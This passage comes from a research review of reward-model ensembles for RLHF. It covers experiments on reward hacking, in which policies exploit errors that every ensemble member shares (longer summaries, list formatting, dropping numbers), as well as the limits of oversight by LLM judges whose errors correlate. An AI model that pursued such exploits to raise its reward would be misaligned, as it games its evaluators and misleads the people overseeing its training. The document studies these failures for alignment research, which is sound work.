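| Helpfulness, 3 billion | 77.9 | 80.5 | 81.6 |

In every row of the table, ensembles whose members differ only in fine-tuning seed (finetune ensembles) score higher than a single reward model, and ensembles whose members were pretrained separately score higher still. On TL;DR at the largest size, the finetune ensemble gained 2.0 points over the single model, and separate pretraining added another 2.7. On Helpfulness, the finetune ensemble achieved 2.6 of the 3.7 points gained with separate pretraining.

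The gains look more modest when compared with those from using a bigger model. An ensemble of five separately pretrained models of 770 million parameters each, 3.85 billion in total, reached 85.0% on TL;DR, about the same as a single model of 3 billion. On Helpfulness, the ensemble scored slightly higher than the larger model, at 79.2% against 77.9%.

The PaLM 2 evaluations gave mostly the same results. At 3 billion parameters, single reward models did significantly worse than ensembles on both tasks. Pretrain ensembles were significantly better than finetune ensembles on TL;DR, but the difference was not significant on Helpfulness, so the case for separate pretraining is stronger on TL;DR.

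### Where quality still fell

The ensembles sometimes failed under reinforcement learning, which moves a policy much further from its starting point than best-of-n does. The next table gives the first evaluator's average score for policies trained with the mean rule. A smaller $\lambda$ lets the policy move further.

| Task and size of each reward model | λ | Single reward model | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
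|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, 220 million | 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| | 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| | 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |
| TL;DR, 770 million | 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| | 0.03 | 1.51 | 1.66 | 1.85 |
| | 0.01 | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |
| TL;DR, 3 billion | 0.1 | 0.79 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| | 0.03 | 1.59 | 2.09 | 2.00 |
| | 0.01 | 1.73 | 2.36 | 2.37 |

With the smallest reward models, which had 220 million parameters, the evaluator's score for the policy eventually fell under every method. It fell latest and least with the pretrain ensemble. At 770 million parameters on TL;DR, the score had peaked and begun to fall with both the single reward model and the finetune ensemble, but was still rising with the pretrain ensemble. Pretrain ensembles showed no decline at any size above 220 million parameters in the experiment.

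At 3 billion parameters, the two kinds of ensemble scored nearly the same on TL;DR under the mean rule. Under the median rule, the pretrain ensemble scored 2.43 at the smallest $\lambda$, compared with 2.21 for the other kind. However, policies trained with the same $\lambda$ can end up at different distances from the starting policy. When Eisenstein and colleagues plotted score against KL divergence, which measures that distance, the pretrain ensembles scored higher.

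These scores probably overstate how well all the methods perform. The PaLM 2 evaluator showed more exploitation than the first evaluator, and its win rates fell as the KL divergence grew. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that an evaluator trained on the ensemble's own preference data can overestimate quality, just as an anchor that shares the ensemble's errors would.

On XSum/NLI the ensembles helped only a little, and separate pretraining made hardly any difference. The researchers suspect that all the reward models there led to the same simple strategy of writing very short summaries.

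### Five exploits that survived the ensemble

The researchers next hand-picked five features on which the trained policies' answers had moved far from both the original policy and the preference data. They tracked each feature as policies trained against a pretrain ensemble and against its individual members, all with 770 million parameters.

Two of the exploits appeared on TL;DR. Training against the ensemble doubled both the length of the summaries and the longest string of characters they shared with the post, so the policy was copying more. In the preference data, the summaries people preferred were slightly longer than the rejected ones and slightly closer to the post's wording. Training made these slight tendencies dominant, and the resulting summaries were far longer than those people had preferred.

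On Helpfulness, the policy learned to write many of its answers as lists. About 8% of answers in the preference data were lists, with roughly the same share among preferred and rejected answers. After training, the share was about 50% for the ensemble and for three of its five members. The bias toward lists therefore does not come from a simple difference between preferred and rejected answers, and the experiment does not explain its source. The bias may also have varied in strength across the five members. Under the mean rule, an error can dominate the policy if enough members share it, even if some do not.

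The last two exploits come from XSum/NLI, where summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers. All ensemble members showed both effects. A summary that leaves out figures has fewer ways to contradict the article, so a reward model for factual support should arguably score it highly. The fault then lies mainly in the objective, which has no term for how informative a summary is, and changing the seeds could not correct that.

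The summarization results also suggest where the shared error came from. The reward models for TL;DR and for XSum/NLI started from the same pretrained models, yet one set pushed length up and the other pushed it down. Pretraining alone cannot explain both directions, so at least part of the bias must come from the fine-tuning data and objective, which were identical for every member of an ensemble.

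The experiment had no human ratings, so it cannot measure how much each exploit lowered quality. Some readers may like lists, and a longer summary can be a better one. The clearest sign of harm is a long-winded reply that every ensemble member scored positively even though it did not answer the user's question.

### Why the members go wrong together

Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the failures to how neural networks behave far from their training data. Earlier work had found that disagreement within an ensemble is a good guide to uncertainty near the boundary between learned classes, but understates uncertainty for inputs unlike any in training. Optimization pushes answers far from the training data, where all the ensemble's members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

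A policy can still exploit an error that ensemble members share, even as their disagreement grows. Suppose five members have each learned a straight-line effect of length, and add 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 points for every ten extra words. They almost agree when two summaries differ in length by a word or two. For a summary with 100 extra words, the bonuses range from 8 to 12, so the members disagree much more. But the mean bonus is 10, the mean minus the standard deviation is about 8.6, and the minimum is 8, so the policy gains by writing more under any of these three scoring rules.

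This also explains how the reward models' rankings of a policy's summaries could agree less and less during training while the models still rewarded the same exploits. The researchers compared how the models ranked five summaries of the same post, all from the same policy. If all five are twice as long as they should be, length hardly affects their order. The models can then rank the summaries differently while giving them all high scores.

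A theorem in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* gives a more hopeful account of averaging. If a reward model is close to the true reward, a policy trained on it also does well on the true reward, and the theorem gives a rate at which averaging brings an ensemble closer to the true reward. However, the theorem measures closeness on answers from the base model, which may hardly ever write a two-hundred-word summary of a short post.

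Eisenstein and colleagues expect other common ways of estimating uncertainty, such as Monte Carlo dropout, to fail for the same reason. Monte Carlo dropout randomly switches off parts of a single network and measures how much its output varies. They recommend methods that explicitly account for how far an answer is from the preference data.

### What a shared starting point fixes

*Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning* (2020) had already reported that, when there is little training data for the final task, models from different pretraining runs make better ensembles than several fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model. Gleave and Irving found little benefit from ensembles in their 2022 experiments on language reward models, and suspected that the shared pretrained model was the reason.

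One reason is that fine-tuning changes a pretrained model very little. *Diverse Lottery Tickets Boost Ensemble from a Single Pretrained Model* (2022) reports that fine-tuning BERT, an earlier language model, with different seeds leaves the final weights close to the pretrained ones, and that ensembles of these models perform only marginally better than a single model.

Researchers often describe this in terms of a loss landscape, in which each setting of a network's weights is a location and the training loss is its height. Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues (2023) report in *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin* that models fine-tuned from one checkpoint end up in the same low-lying basin, which limits their diversity. Forcing them out of the basin made the ensemble worse because they lost the benefits of pretraining, though there was still some room for improvement inside it. Lion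 (2024) argues in *How Good is a Single Basin?* that one basin could be enough for a diverse ensemble if the search for members is good enough. Changing the seed and fine-tuning as usual is a weak way to search it.

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) put numbers on the cost of a shared history in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*. They trained small language models that followed one training run up to a certain point, then continued separately with the remaining data in different orders. For each ensemble they measured the spread, which is the improvement in prediction from pooling the members instead of using an average one. If the members share a fraction $b/T$ of their training, the fraction of spread they lose, relative to fully independent models, is roughly

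$$0.857\left(\frac{b}{T}\right)^{0.445}.$$

Models that separate halfway through the run lose about 63% of the spread. By extrapolation, those that separate with a tenth of the run left would lose about 82%. Members of a finetune ensemble share all of pretraining, so the ensemble belongs near the late-separation end of this curve. The formula cannot hold all the way to that end, because it would give models that never separate 14% of the spread, when they should have none.

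Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular shortcut, reduces the spread further. It trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights fixed, so each extra ensemble member takes little storage. In the same experiments, LoRA members had between a quarter and a half of the spread of members that separated at the same point but had all their weights trained.

As models grow, the spread between independent training runs and the error left after pooling them both shrink, but the leftover error shrinks faster. Pooling would therefore remove a greater share of the error in larger models. The size of this effect depends on an estimate of how unpredictable text is even for a perfect model. All these results concern predicting text, and fine-tuning on preferences may behave differently.

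Language models that act as judges show a similar result. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges from the same model, Qwen-2.5-7B, with the same method and different seeds. The two judges' errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models in the panel. Adding the second judge raised the panel's effective number of members by only 0.11.

### Evidence from later reward models

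The original experiment used reward models of at most 3 billion parameters, and current ones are often much larger. Repeating it directly at today's sizes would require pretraining a large model several times, and no one seems to have done this. The members of some later ensembles share even more than those of the 2023 finetune ensembles did. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) attached ten separate output layers to a single 2-billion-parameter model, Gemma. The ten members had 20,480 trainable parameters in total and shared everything else.

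Ensembles of this kind can still be useful. *Reusing Embeddings* (2025) trained ten small reward models on the fixed numerical representations that a language model computes for each answer, using answers from three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. It reproduced the finding that averaging reduces exploitation, but the benefit faded when fewer than 5% of the preference labels were wrong. Averaging may have mainly removed errors that individual members had picked up from noisy labels, which would explain why it helped less when the labels were cleaner.

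The more recent *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) found the same failure with an exact measure of quality. It trained a policy on grade-school maths problems using the combined judgements of several models. The combined score was smoother than a single evaluator's, but late in training it kept rising while the share of correct answers fell, just as it had with one evaluator. Since maths answers are either right or wrong, this decline cannot be an artefact of a biased evaluator.

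*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined what reward models take over from the models they are built on. It tested ten leading open reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. Each scored every entry in its vocabulary as a reply to a question that calls for a one-word answer. When the question was about the greatest thing ever, a Gemma-based model ranked versions of "Love" highest, while a Llama-based model from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, ranked versions of "Freedom" highest.

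The pattern held over 54 versions of the question. Llama-based reward models tended to give higher scores to words about individual achievement, and Gemma-based ones to words about relationships. The probabilities that the underlying models assigned to these words before any reward training showed the same difference. An earlier analysis of ten such models, *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), attributed over a quarter of the variation between their rankings to the choice of base model.

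To rule out differences in training, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, with identical data and settings. On a set of about 77,000 preferences, the gap between the Llama and Gemma reward models narrowed at first, then stopped closing about a third of the way through. With another dataset, the two converged after roughly 100,000 preferences. Reward models built on Qwen, a third family, still differed from both after 100,000.

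Christian and colleagues did not build ensembles, but their results imply that if every member starts from Llama, each one probably inherits Llama's leanings, and averaging will preserve them. Separate pretraining with new seeds may not help much, because the runs in a pretrain ensemble share the same design and source of text. The Helpfulness reward models of 2023 were trained on about 22,000 preference examples, well below the number that closed the gap between Llama and Gemma. However, the evidence comes mainly from one-word answers and two dimensions of value, and a leaning towards "Freedom" isn't clearly an error.

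Other evidence counts against a lasting influence from the base model. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) studied how a prefix added to the text can shift a reward model's preferences. Before reward training, each base model had its own characteristic pattern. After training, the patterns were very similar, which suggests that most of this bias came from the training itself. The two findings can both be true because they concern different biases. The second is hardly better for an ensemble than the first, because while members with the same base model share the errors they inherit from it, all members can share errors learned from the preference data, even if their base models differ.

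Favoring longer answers looks like an error of the second kind, and reward models newer than those of 2023 still make it. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists length among the stylistic features that reward models exploit. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), two 8-billion-parameter reward models showed rank correlations of 0.37 and 0.27 between an answer's length and its score. Some of this correlation may be justified, because longer answers are sometimes better.

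People also tend to choose longer answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate that always choosing the longer answer would match about 57% of human choices in two large preference datasets. A reward model that predicts those choices well will tend to learn some preference for length, whatever its seed. The paper also describes two corrections for removing that preference afterwards. They weakened the link between length and score but made the reward models less accurate overall. On prompts where annotators preferred the longer answer, the failure rate more than doubled.

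## Tests with a synthetic true reward and with active learning

Measuring shared error requires a standard of quality from outside the ensemble. Researchers can create one by replacing the annotators with a large reward model and treating its scores as the truth. In such experiments, Coste and colleagues found that cautious ensembles removed most exploitation, although the members differed only in random seed. But in an earlier study with human labels, *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) used disagreement within a similar ensemble to choose which comparisons to label, and it worked no better than choosing at random.

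### A reward model in the annotators' place

Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced tests with a synthetic true reward in 2023. A large "gold" reward model scores pairs of answers, and smaller reward models learn from the resulting preferences. A policy then trains against the small models, and the gold model's scores show whether the policy's answers are really improving. Since this requires no annotators, researchers can measure quality at every stage of training. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) explain in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a small network imitating a large one stands in for a real reward model imitating human judgement, which a reward model generally cannot represent exactly.

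Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold model from AlpacaFarm, a project that simulates training on human feedback. The policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a family of open language models, and the ensemble members were Pythia models with 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters. The policy wrote two answers to each of 46,000 instructions, and the gold model's scores determined which answer was labeled better. Because human annotators often disagree on about a quarter of comparisons, the researchers made a second version of the dataset with 25% of the labels flipped.

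Each ensemble was a finetune ensemble of five, whose members trained on identical data, including the same flipped labels. The researchers compared single reward models with the mean rule and two cautious rules. One was the minimum, and the other subtracted a multiple $w$ of the variance from the mean:

$$r_{\text{cautious}} = \bar r - w\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(r_i-\bar r)^2.$$

They set $w$ to 0.5 for best-of-n, though most reasonable values worked well. Squaring makes the penalty light for small disagreements and heavy for large ones. The penalty would subtract 0.01 points from the sound answer in the first section's invented example and 2.2 from the overrated one.

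### Results for best-of-n and PPO

For best-of-n, the researchers sampled up to 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 instructions. Ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models raised the final gold score by about 30% over the average single reward model when the labels were clean, and by about 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. As the number of answers grew, the gold score never fell with either cautious rule, but it did fall with the mean rule when the labels were noisy.

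The percentages are hard to interpret because the zero point of a reward model's scale is arbitrary. A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 is a gain of 75%, but if every score were one point higher, the same rise would be a gain of 21%. Win rates don't depend on the zero point. In the experiment with the 75% gain, the ensembles' answers beat a single reward model's on about 58% of instructions, where 50% would mean no difference. The table gives the win rates for the variance penalty with noisy labels.

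| Size of each member | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 61.3 | 59.0 |
| 44 million | 58.2 | 63.0 |
| 1.3 billion | 73.8 | 63.1 |

At the two larger sizes, averaging alone produced most of the best-of-n advantage. The mean rule reached 57.8% and 72.3%, within 1.5 points of the variance penalty. Using a cautious rule mattered more under PPO, where the mean rule reached only 50.8% with the smallest members and 56.2% with the largest.

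Under PPO, the cautious rules alone reduced exploitation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without a noticeable loss of quality. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as heavy, which significantly lowered the policy's final gold score. With the light penalty, the ensembles remained stable when the researchers extended training from 3,000 to 10,000 steps. The ensembles still helped when 35% of the labels were wrong.

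With noisy labels, the variance of the members' scores grew about two and a half times during training under the mean rule, as one would expect if the policy was finding answers that only some members overrated. Under a variance penalty with $w = 0.1$, the variance grew by about 20%. That penalty acts directly on the variance, so the smaller growth doesn't show that the policy was exploiting fewer shared errors.

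### Does a synthetic truth hide shared errors?

These results were more encouraging than those of Eisenstein and colleagues, who used human labels and found exploits that every ensemble member rewarded. One possible reason is that a gold model is too similar to the ensemble members for them to share many errors. Both are neural networks that score text, and the gold model also supplies the members' labels. If the gold model overvalues lists and the members learn to do the same, the experiment counts this as accuracy, whereas the same preference could be a shared error if the labels came from humans.

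The label noise supports part of this explanation. After 25% of the labels are flipped at random, the answer that the gold model scores higher is still labeled better 75% of the time, whatever its length or tone, so a reward model with enough data would still learn to rank answers correctly. By contrast, annotators who choose the longer of two equally good answers push every member in the same direction, and more of their labels strengthen the bias. Random flips probably cause errors that depend more on how each member happens to fit the flipped labels, and averaging can reduce those errors.

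Other details of the experiment suggest that errors specific to individual reward models caused much of the exploitation. With clean labels, Coste and colleagues had difficulty observing exploitation under best-of-n. Where it did appear, it varied between ensemble members. The reward model with the highest validation loss was not exploited, while others with lower losses were.

The evidence from member size is mixed. Larger members can copy the gold model more closely, so if resemblance matters, they should share less error and gain more from averaging. The best-of-n results fit this prediction, with the win rate rising from 58.2% at 44 million parameters to 73.8% at 1.3 billion. But the PPO win rate hardly changed, even though the researchers trained against the largest members for twice as many steps. Larger networks may also differ more from one another in how they fit the flipped labels,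 which would raise the best-of-n win rate for a different reason.

*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) used OPT models for both the reward model being tested (1.3 billion parameters) and the gold model (6.7 billion). Three output layers on one shared network largely prevented the fall in gold score that a single reward model produced under PPO. Coste and colleagues had a similar result with ensemble members and a gold model from different projects, so the members and the gold model do not have to come from the same family.

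Ensemble members can also share some errors when the true reward is synthetic. Ackermann and colleagues show that when a reward model cannot represent the true reward exactly, the best fit to the original policy's answers is generally not the best fit to the trained policy's answers, even with unlimited data. Five members of the same size, trained on the same comparisons, would tend towards the same imperfect fit and make similar mistakes on the trained policy's answers.

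The gold model may also miss errors that matter to people. Asked for the closest airport to Seattle, a policy trained with the variance penalty placed Seattle-Tacoma "about 70 miles east of the city", though the airport is a short drive south. Coste and colleagues present this answer as an improvement because the policy trained on a single reward model gave a long, repetitive reply. The policy is small and may lack the correct distance, so the mistake isn't clear evidence of exploitation. But if neither the gold model nor the reward models trained on its labels can check distances, the experiment won't detect invented ones. A gold model is a single anchor in Afrin and Shihab's sense, so its own errors limit what the experiment can reveal.

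A direct test would be to train the same ensembles once on gold labels and once on human labels, then have people rate the resulting policies. Coste and colleagues did not make this comparison. For now, random label noise looks like a better-supported explanation for the hopeful result than the gold model's similarity to the reward models trained on its labels.

### Choosing which comparisons to label

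Gleave and Irving wanted to train reward models with fewer human labels. At five minutes each, 100,000 comparisons would take one person about four years of full-time work. Active learning is meant to reduce this work by having people label only the most informative examples.

Disagreement within an ensemble seems a natural way to find these examples. A single reward model may give each of two summaries a 50% chance of winning because it has too little data, or because the summaries are equally good and people would be divided too. More labels help mainly in the first case. If the members of an ensemble confidently predict different winners, at least some of them are wrong, and a label can help correct them.

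Gleave and Irving tested the idea on about 93,000 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. The members of their main ensemble were copies of one 417-million-parameter language model, each with a new output layer, and the researchers fine-tuned all the weights. To make the members more varied, they trained each on a random half of the selected comparisons, counted twice. At each step, they drew 16 unlabeled pairs, chose one and revealed the annotators' choice, until they had 4,096 labels. They compared four ways of choosing:

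- Random choice.
- The pair with a predicted outcome closest to 50%.
- The pair on which the members' predicted probabilities had the greatest variance.
- Thompson sampling, which picks a member at random and selects the example to which that member gives the highest score.

Across five training seeds, none of the other methods produced a significantly more accurate reward model than random choice did. The same was true with 1,024 labels and when the researchers tested the reward models on summaries of news articles. However, all the pairs came from an existing dataset, and newly written pairs might have been more informative.

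Gleave and Irving also used a synthetic true reward to test whether disagreement itself was the problem. They trained one reward model on all the human comparisons and used it to generate the labels for new ensembles, so they could calculate each ensemble's error exactly and compare it with the disagreement among its members. The rank correlation between error and disagreement was about 0.25 with three members and peaked at 0.36 with 42. By their calculation, disagreement explained no more than 13% of the variation in error.

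Gleave and Irving suspect that the shared pretrained model caused the poor results. Fine-tuned models stay close to the pretrained model, so they need relatively few labels but also remain similar to one another. Choosing comparisons by disagreement had worked better in earlier research on simulated robots and Atari games, where it helped in about three-quarters of the tasks. The reward models in that research did not share a pretrained language model. Gleave and Irving recommended pretraining several smaller models but did not test such an ensemble. Eisenstein and colleagues later found that separate pretraining increased disagreement and reduced exploitation, which fits Gleave and Irving's explanation.

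Gleave and Irving also thought that thousands of members might be enough, since the correlation rose with the size of the ensemble. This seems optimistic. If the members' scores are normally distributed, a variance estimated from $n$ of them has a relative standard error of $\sqrt{2/(n-1)}$, which is 100% for three members, 22% for 42 and 4% for 1,000. An ensemble of 42 therefore already measures disagreement fairly precisely, and even a perfect measurement would miss errors that the members share. However, a correlation of 0.36 is not as poor as it looks, because even an ideal measure of uncertainty predicts only the likely size of an error, and an uncertain prediction can still be right.

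A difference in the answers being scored helps reconcile the two studies. Coste and colleagues optimized a policy to produce high-scoring answers, and disagreement among the ensemble members grew during optimization. Gleave and Irving's ensembles scored a fixed set of existing summaries, which had not been optimized against those ensembles. Disagreement may be a better warning of errors during optimization than on a fixed dataset, at least for errors that only some members make. Averaging the members' scores can reduce individual errors even when disagreement is a poor guide to where they are.

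### Ensembles as a baseline in 2026

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) compares its own method, SignCert-PO, with a baseline that uses three reward models and Coste and colleagues' variance penalty. The gold model, which stands in for the true reward, was an open 8-billion-parameter reward model for the smaller policies and GPT-4.1 Nano for the larger ones. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the gold model preferred the policy's answer to one written by a person.

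| Task and policy | Before training | Single reward model | Ensemble of three | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 | 60.0 |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 | 66.0 |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 | 72.0 |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 | 91.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 48.6 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 50.8 |

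On summarization, with all four policies, the ensemble did worse than a single reward model, and it left the smallest policy worse than before training. On AlpacaFarm, which Coste and colleagues had also used, the ensemble prevented most or all of the decline that a single reward model caused, but the policies hardly improved. Using a synthetic true reward evidently does not guarantee that an ensemble will succeed.

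The comparison was somewhat unfavorable to the ensemble. Its members were smaller than the single reward model, to limit total size, though larger members did not improve the result for the 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy on TL;DR. The ensemble also had only three members, and Coste and colleagues had seen a noticeable gain from a fourth and little from a fifth. Four of the six ensemble results come from a single training run.

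SignCert-PO uses only one reward model. During training, the policy writes several answers to each prompt, and an answer becomes more likely if its score is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. SignCert-PO calculates how much the reward model's output layer would have to change to move an answer to the other side of the average:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar h \rVert}.$$

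Here $A_j$ is the answer's score minus the group average, $h_j$ is the network's internal representation of the answer, and $\bar h$ is the average representation. The method reduces the influence of answers with a small $\Delta_j$ and reverses the influence of the most fragile ones. This somewhat resembles using an imaginary ensemble of slightly different output layers. The method can still miss an error that persists under every small change to the output layer. With a very light KL penalty of 0.001, the gold score collapsed with SignCert-PO too.

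The second comparison used much smaller reward models. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) trained policies against a 70-million-parameter model and treated an 8-billion-parameter model as the true reward. They ran their own method with five random seeds and compared it with an ensemble baseline that followed Eisenstein and colleagues. The ensemble improved the true reward only slightly over the starting policy. Its worst-case reward was also lower than their method's, but that comparison favors their method because it was designed to maximize the worst case.

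Their method assumes that the reward model's score has a known correlation $\kappa$ with true quality on the starting policy's answers. It then trains the policy for the worst true reward consistent with that correlation. If $R$ is the score, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 on those answers, the objective is

$$\kappa\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] - \sqrt{1-\kappa^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R]^2}.$$

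The $\chi^2$ divergence is another measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The penalty therefore does not depend on disagreement between reward models, and it can restrain a policy even when they all make the same mistake. The correlation is unknown in practice, so the researchers chose 0.4 for the language task after trying several values. This value gives the penalty about 2.3 times the weight of the score.

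An ensemble's mean could also serve as the score in this objective. Suppose true quality has variance 1, and the error in the ensemble's mean has variance $v$ and is independent of quality. Then $\kappa = 1/\sqrt{1+v}$, and the penalty's weight relative to the score is $\sqrt{v}$. If each member's error has variance 1 and any two members' errors have a correlation of 0.5, this weight is 1 for a single reward model, 0.77 for five members and 0.71 for an unlimited number. Because the members share errors, an ensemble of any size would still need most of the penalty used for a single model.

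## Judges from different model families

In most ensembles described so far, the members shared a pretrained model, preference data or both. Developers can instead combine evaluators from several companies, whose models differ in design, pretraining text and fine-tuning. Most research on such panels is about language models prompted as judges, and it suggests that mixing companies removes only a small part of the shared error.

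### Nine judges from seven developers

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli used nine models from seven developers as judges, two each from OpenAI and Meta and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. The judges read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labeled each pair, and a judge's answer counted as wrong if it differed from the most common label. On 1,000 pairs, the judges' error rates ranged from 28% to 36%.

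Judges this inaccurate will sometimes be wrong together by chance. The phi coefficient corrects for that. If two judges are wrong at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and both are wrong at rate $p_{12}$, then

$$\phi = \frac{p_{12} - p_1p_2}{\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}}.$$

Phi is 0 for independent judges and 1 for judges that fail on exactly the same items. It averaged 0.39 over the 36 pairs of judges. Two judges that are each wrong on 32.5% of items would both be wrong on 11% if they were independent, but at a phi of 0.39 they are both wrong on 19%. By the effective-number formula, the nine judges are equivalent to 2.18 independent ones.

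Judges may also fail together because some items are hard for everyone. To check this, Kohli grouped the items by how much the 100 people disagreed and shuffled each judge's errors within the groups. The shuffled errors had an average correlation of only 0.06. Some items may still be hard for language models and easy for people, but an error that all members share damages an ensemble whatever its cause.

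Kohli then simulated a panel of judges that made mistakes at their usual rates for each level of difficulty but voted independently. The table compares the simulated panel's accuracy, in percent, with the real panel's on four tasks.

| Task | Best single judge | Majority of nine | Simulated independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first source | 71.8 | 72.0 | 94.0 |
| Sentence pairs, second source | 84.2 | 77.7 | 91.7 |
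| Choosing the likelier explanation | 91.2 | 88.7 | 96.3 |
| Choosing the better of two answers | 95.5 | 92.7 | 99.5 |

The last task comes from RewardBench, a test for reward models, and is the closest of the four to what a reward model does. On that task, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.0 independent judges. The best single judge beat the panel on three of the four tasks, although identifying that judge requires the correct labels.

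Better ways of counting the votes hardly helped. Weighting judges by accuracy, or estimating their error rates from the votes alone, closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. Weights based on the correlations closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority on the explanation task. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation on the first task to 0.46.

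Some of these errors are debatable. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the first 1,000 sentence pairs, and on 22 of those, fewer than half the people chose the winning label. But on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number was still only 2.67.

### How much the developer matters

In two of the 36 pairs, both judges came from the same developer, and their errors were only slightly more correlated than those of other pairs. The most correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Chen (2026) made the same comparison in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, using the answers of 15 models from nine providers to benchmark questions.

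| Test | Same developer | Different developers |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Kohli, RewardBench | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |

These differences help a developer little. Lowering the correlation from 0.44 to 0.39 raises the effective number of independent judges in a five-member panel from 1.8 to 2.0.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied many more models, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. It measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong, which excludes agreement on right answers. On Stanford's leaderboard, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% if errors were random. On Hugging Face's, with 349 models and usually nine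 wrong options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

Part of this excess may come from the questions, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. The measure also can't be used on judges that compare two answers, since two judges that both choose the worse answer always agree. For those judges, the important quantity is how often they are wrong together, which phi captures.

Models from different companies can also make very similar errors. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two models.

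### Stronger models make more similar mistakes

Kim and colleagues also used a regression to separate the effects of company, design and accuracy. On the Stanford leaderboard, two models from the same company matched on their errors 2 percentage points more often than other pairs. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched 13.5 points more often than two of average accuracy. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, accuracy added 5 points, a shared company 7 and a shared base design 8.

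Errors in the answer key could produce some of this pattern. When the key is wrong on a question, strong models that agree on the true answer all count as making the same mistake.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a different measure, chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA). It starts with $c_{\text{obs}}$, the probability that two models would choose the same option if each picked at random according to its own stated probabilities. It then corrects for the agreement expected from independent models. If the models give the correct option average probabilities $a_1$ and $a_2$, and every question has $m$ options,

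$$c_{\text{exp}} = a_1a_2 + \frac{(1-a_1)(1-a_2)}{m-1}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

The first term in $c_{\text{exp}}$ covers cases where both models are right, and the second covers those where both choose the same wrong option by chance. Suppose two models are each 70% accurate on questions with four options. They would agree 52% of the time by chance, so an actual agreement of 76% gives a $\kappa$ of 0.5. Without the correction, accurate models would look similar because they are often right.

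Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. On both benchmarks, more accurate models made more similar errors. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models that had been fine-tuned to follow instructions. Using Mamba, an alternative to the usual network design, did not seem to be enough to restore diversity. Why models converge is still an open question.

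Kohli's panel shows a smaller version of the same effect. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven companies reduced the effective number from 2.18 to 1.93. A developer who picks the strongest model from each company may therefore get less variety than they would expect from the list of names.

### When every model fails at once

All these measures compare models two at a time. Chen shows that, for three or more models, no such measure can determine how often they all fail together. Suppose three judges are each wrong half the time, and any two of them err independently. The pairwise correlations are then all zero, but all three judges could be wrong together anywhere from never to a quarter of the time.

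| Pattern of errors | All three wrong | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 12.5% | 50% |
| Always one or three wrong | 25% | 25% |
| Always none or two wrong | 0% | 75% |

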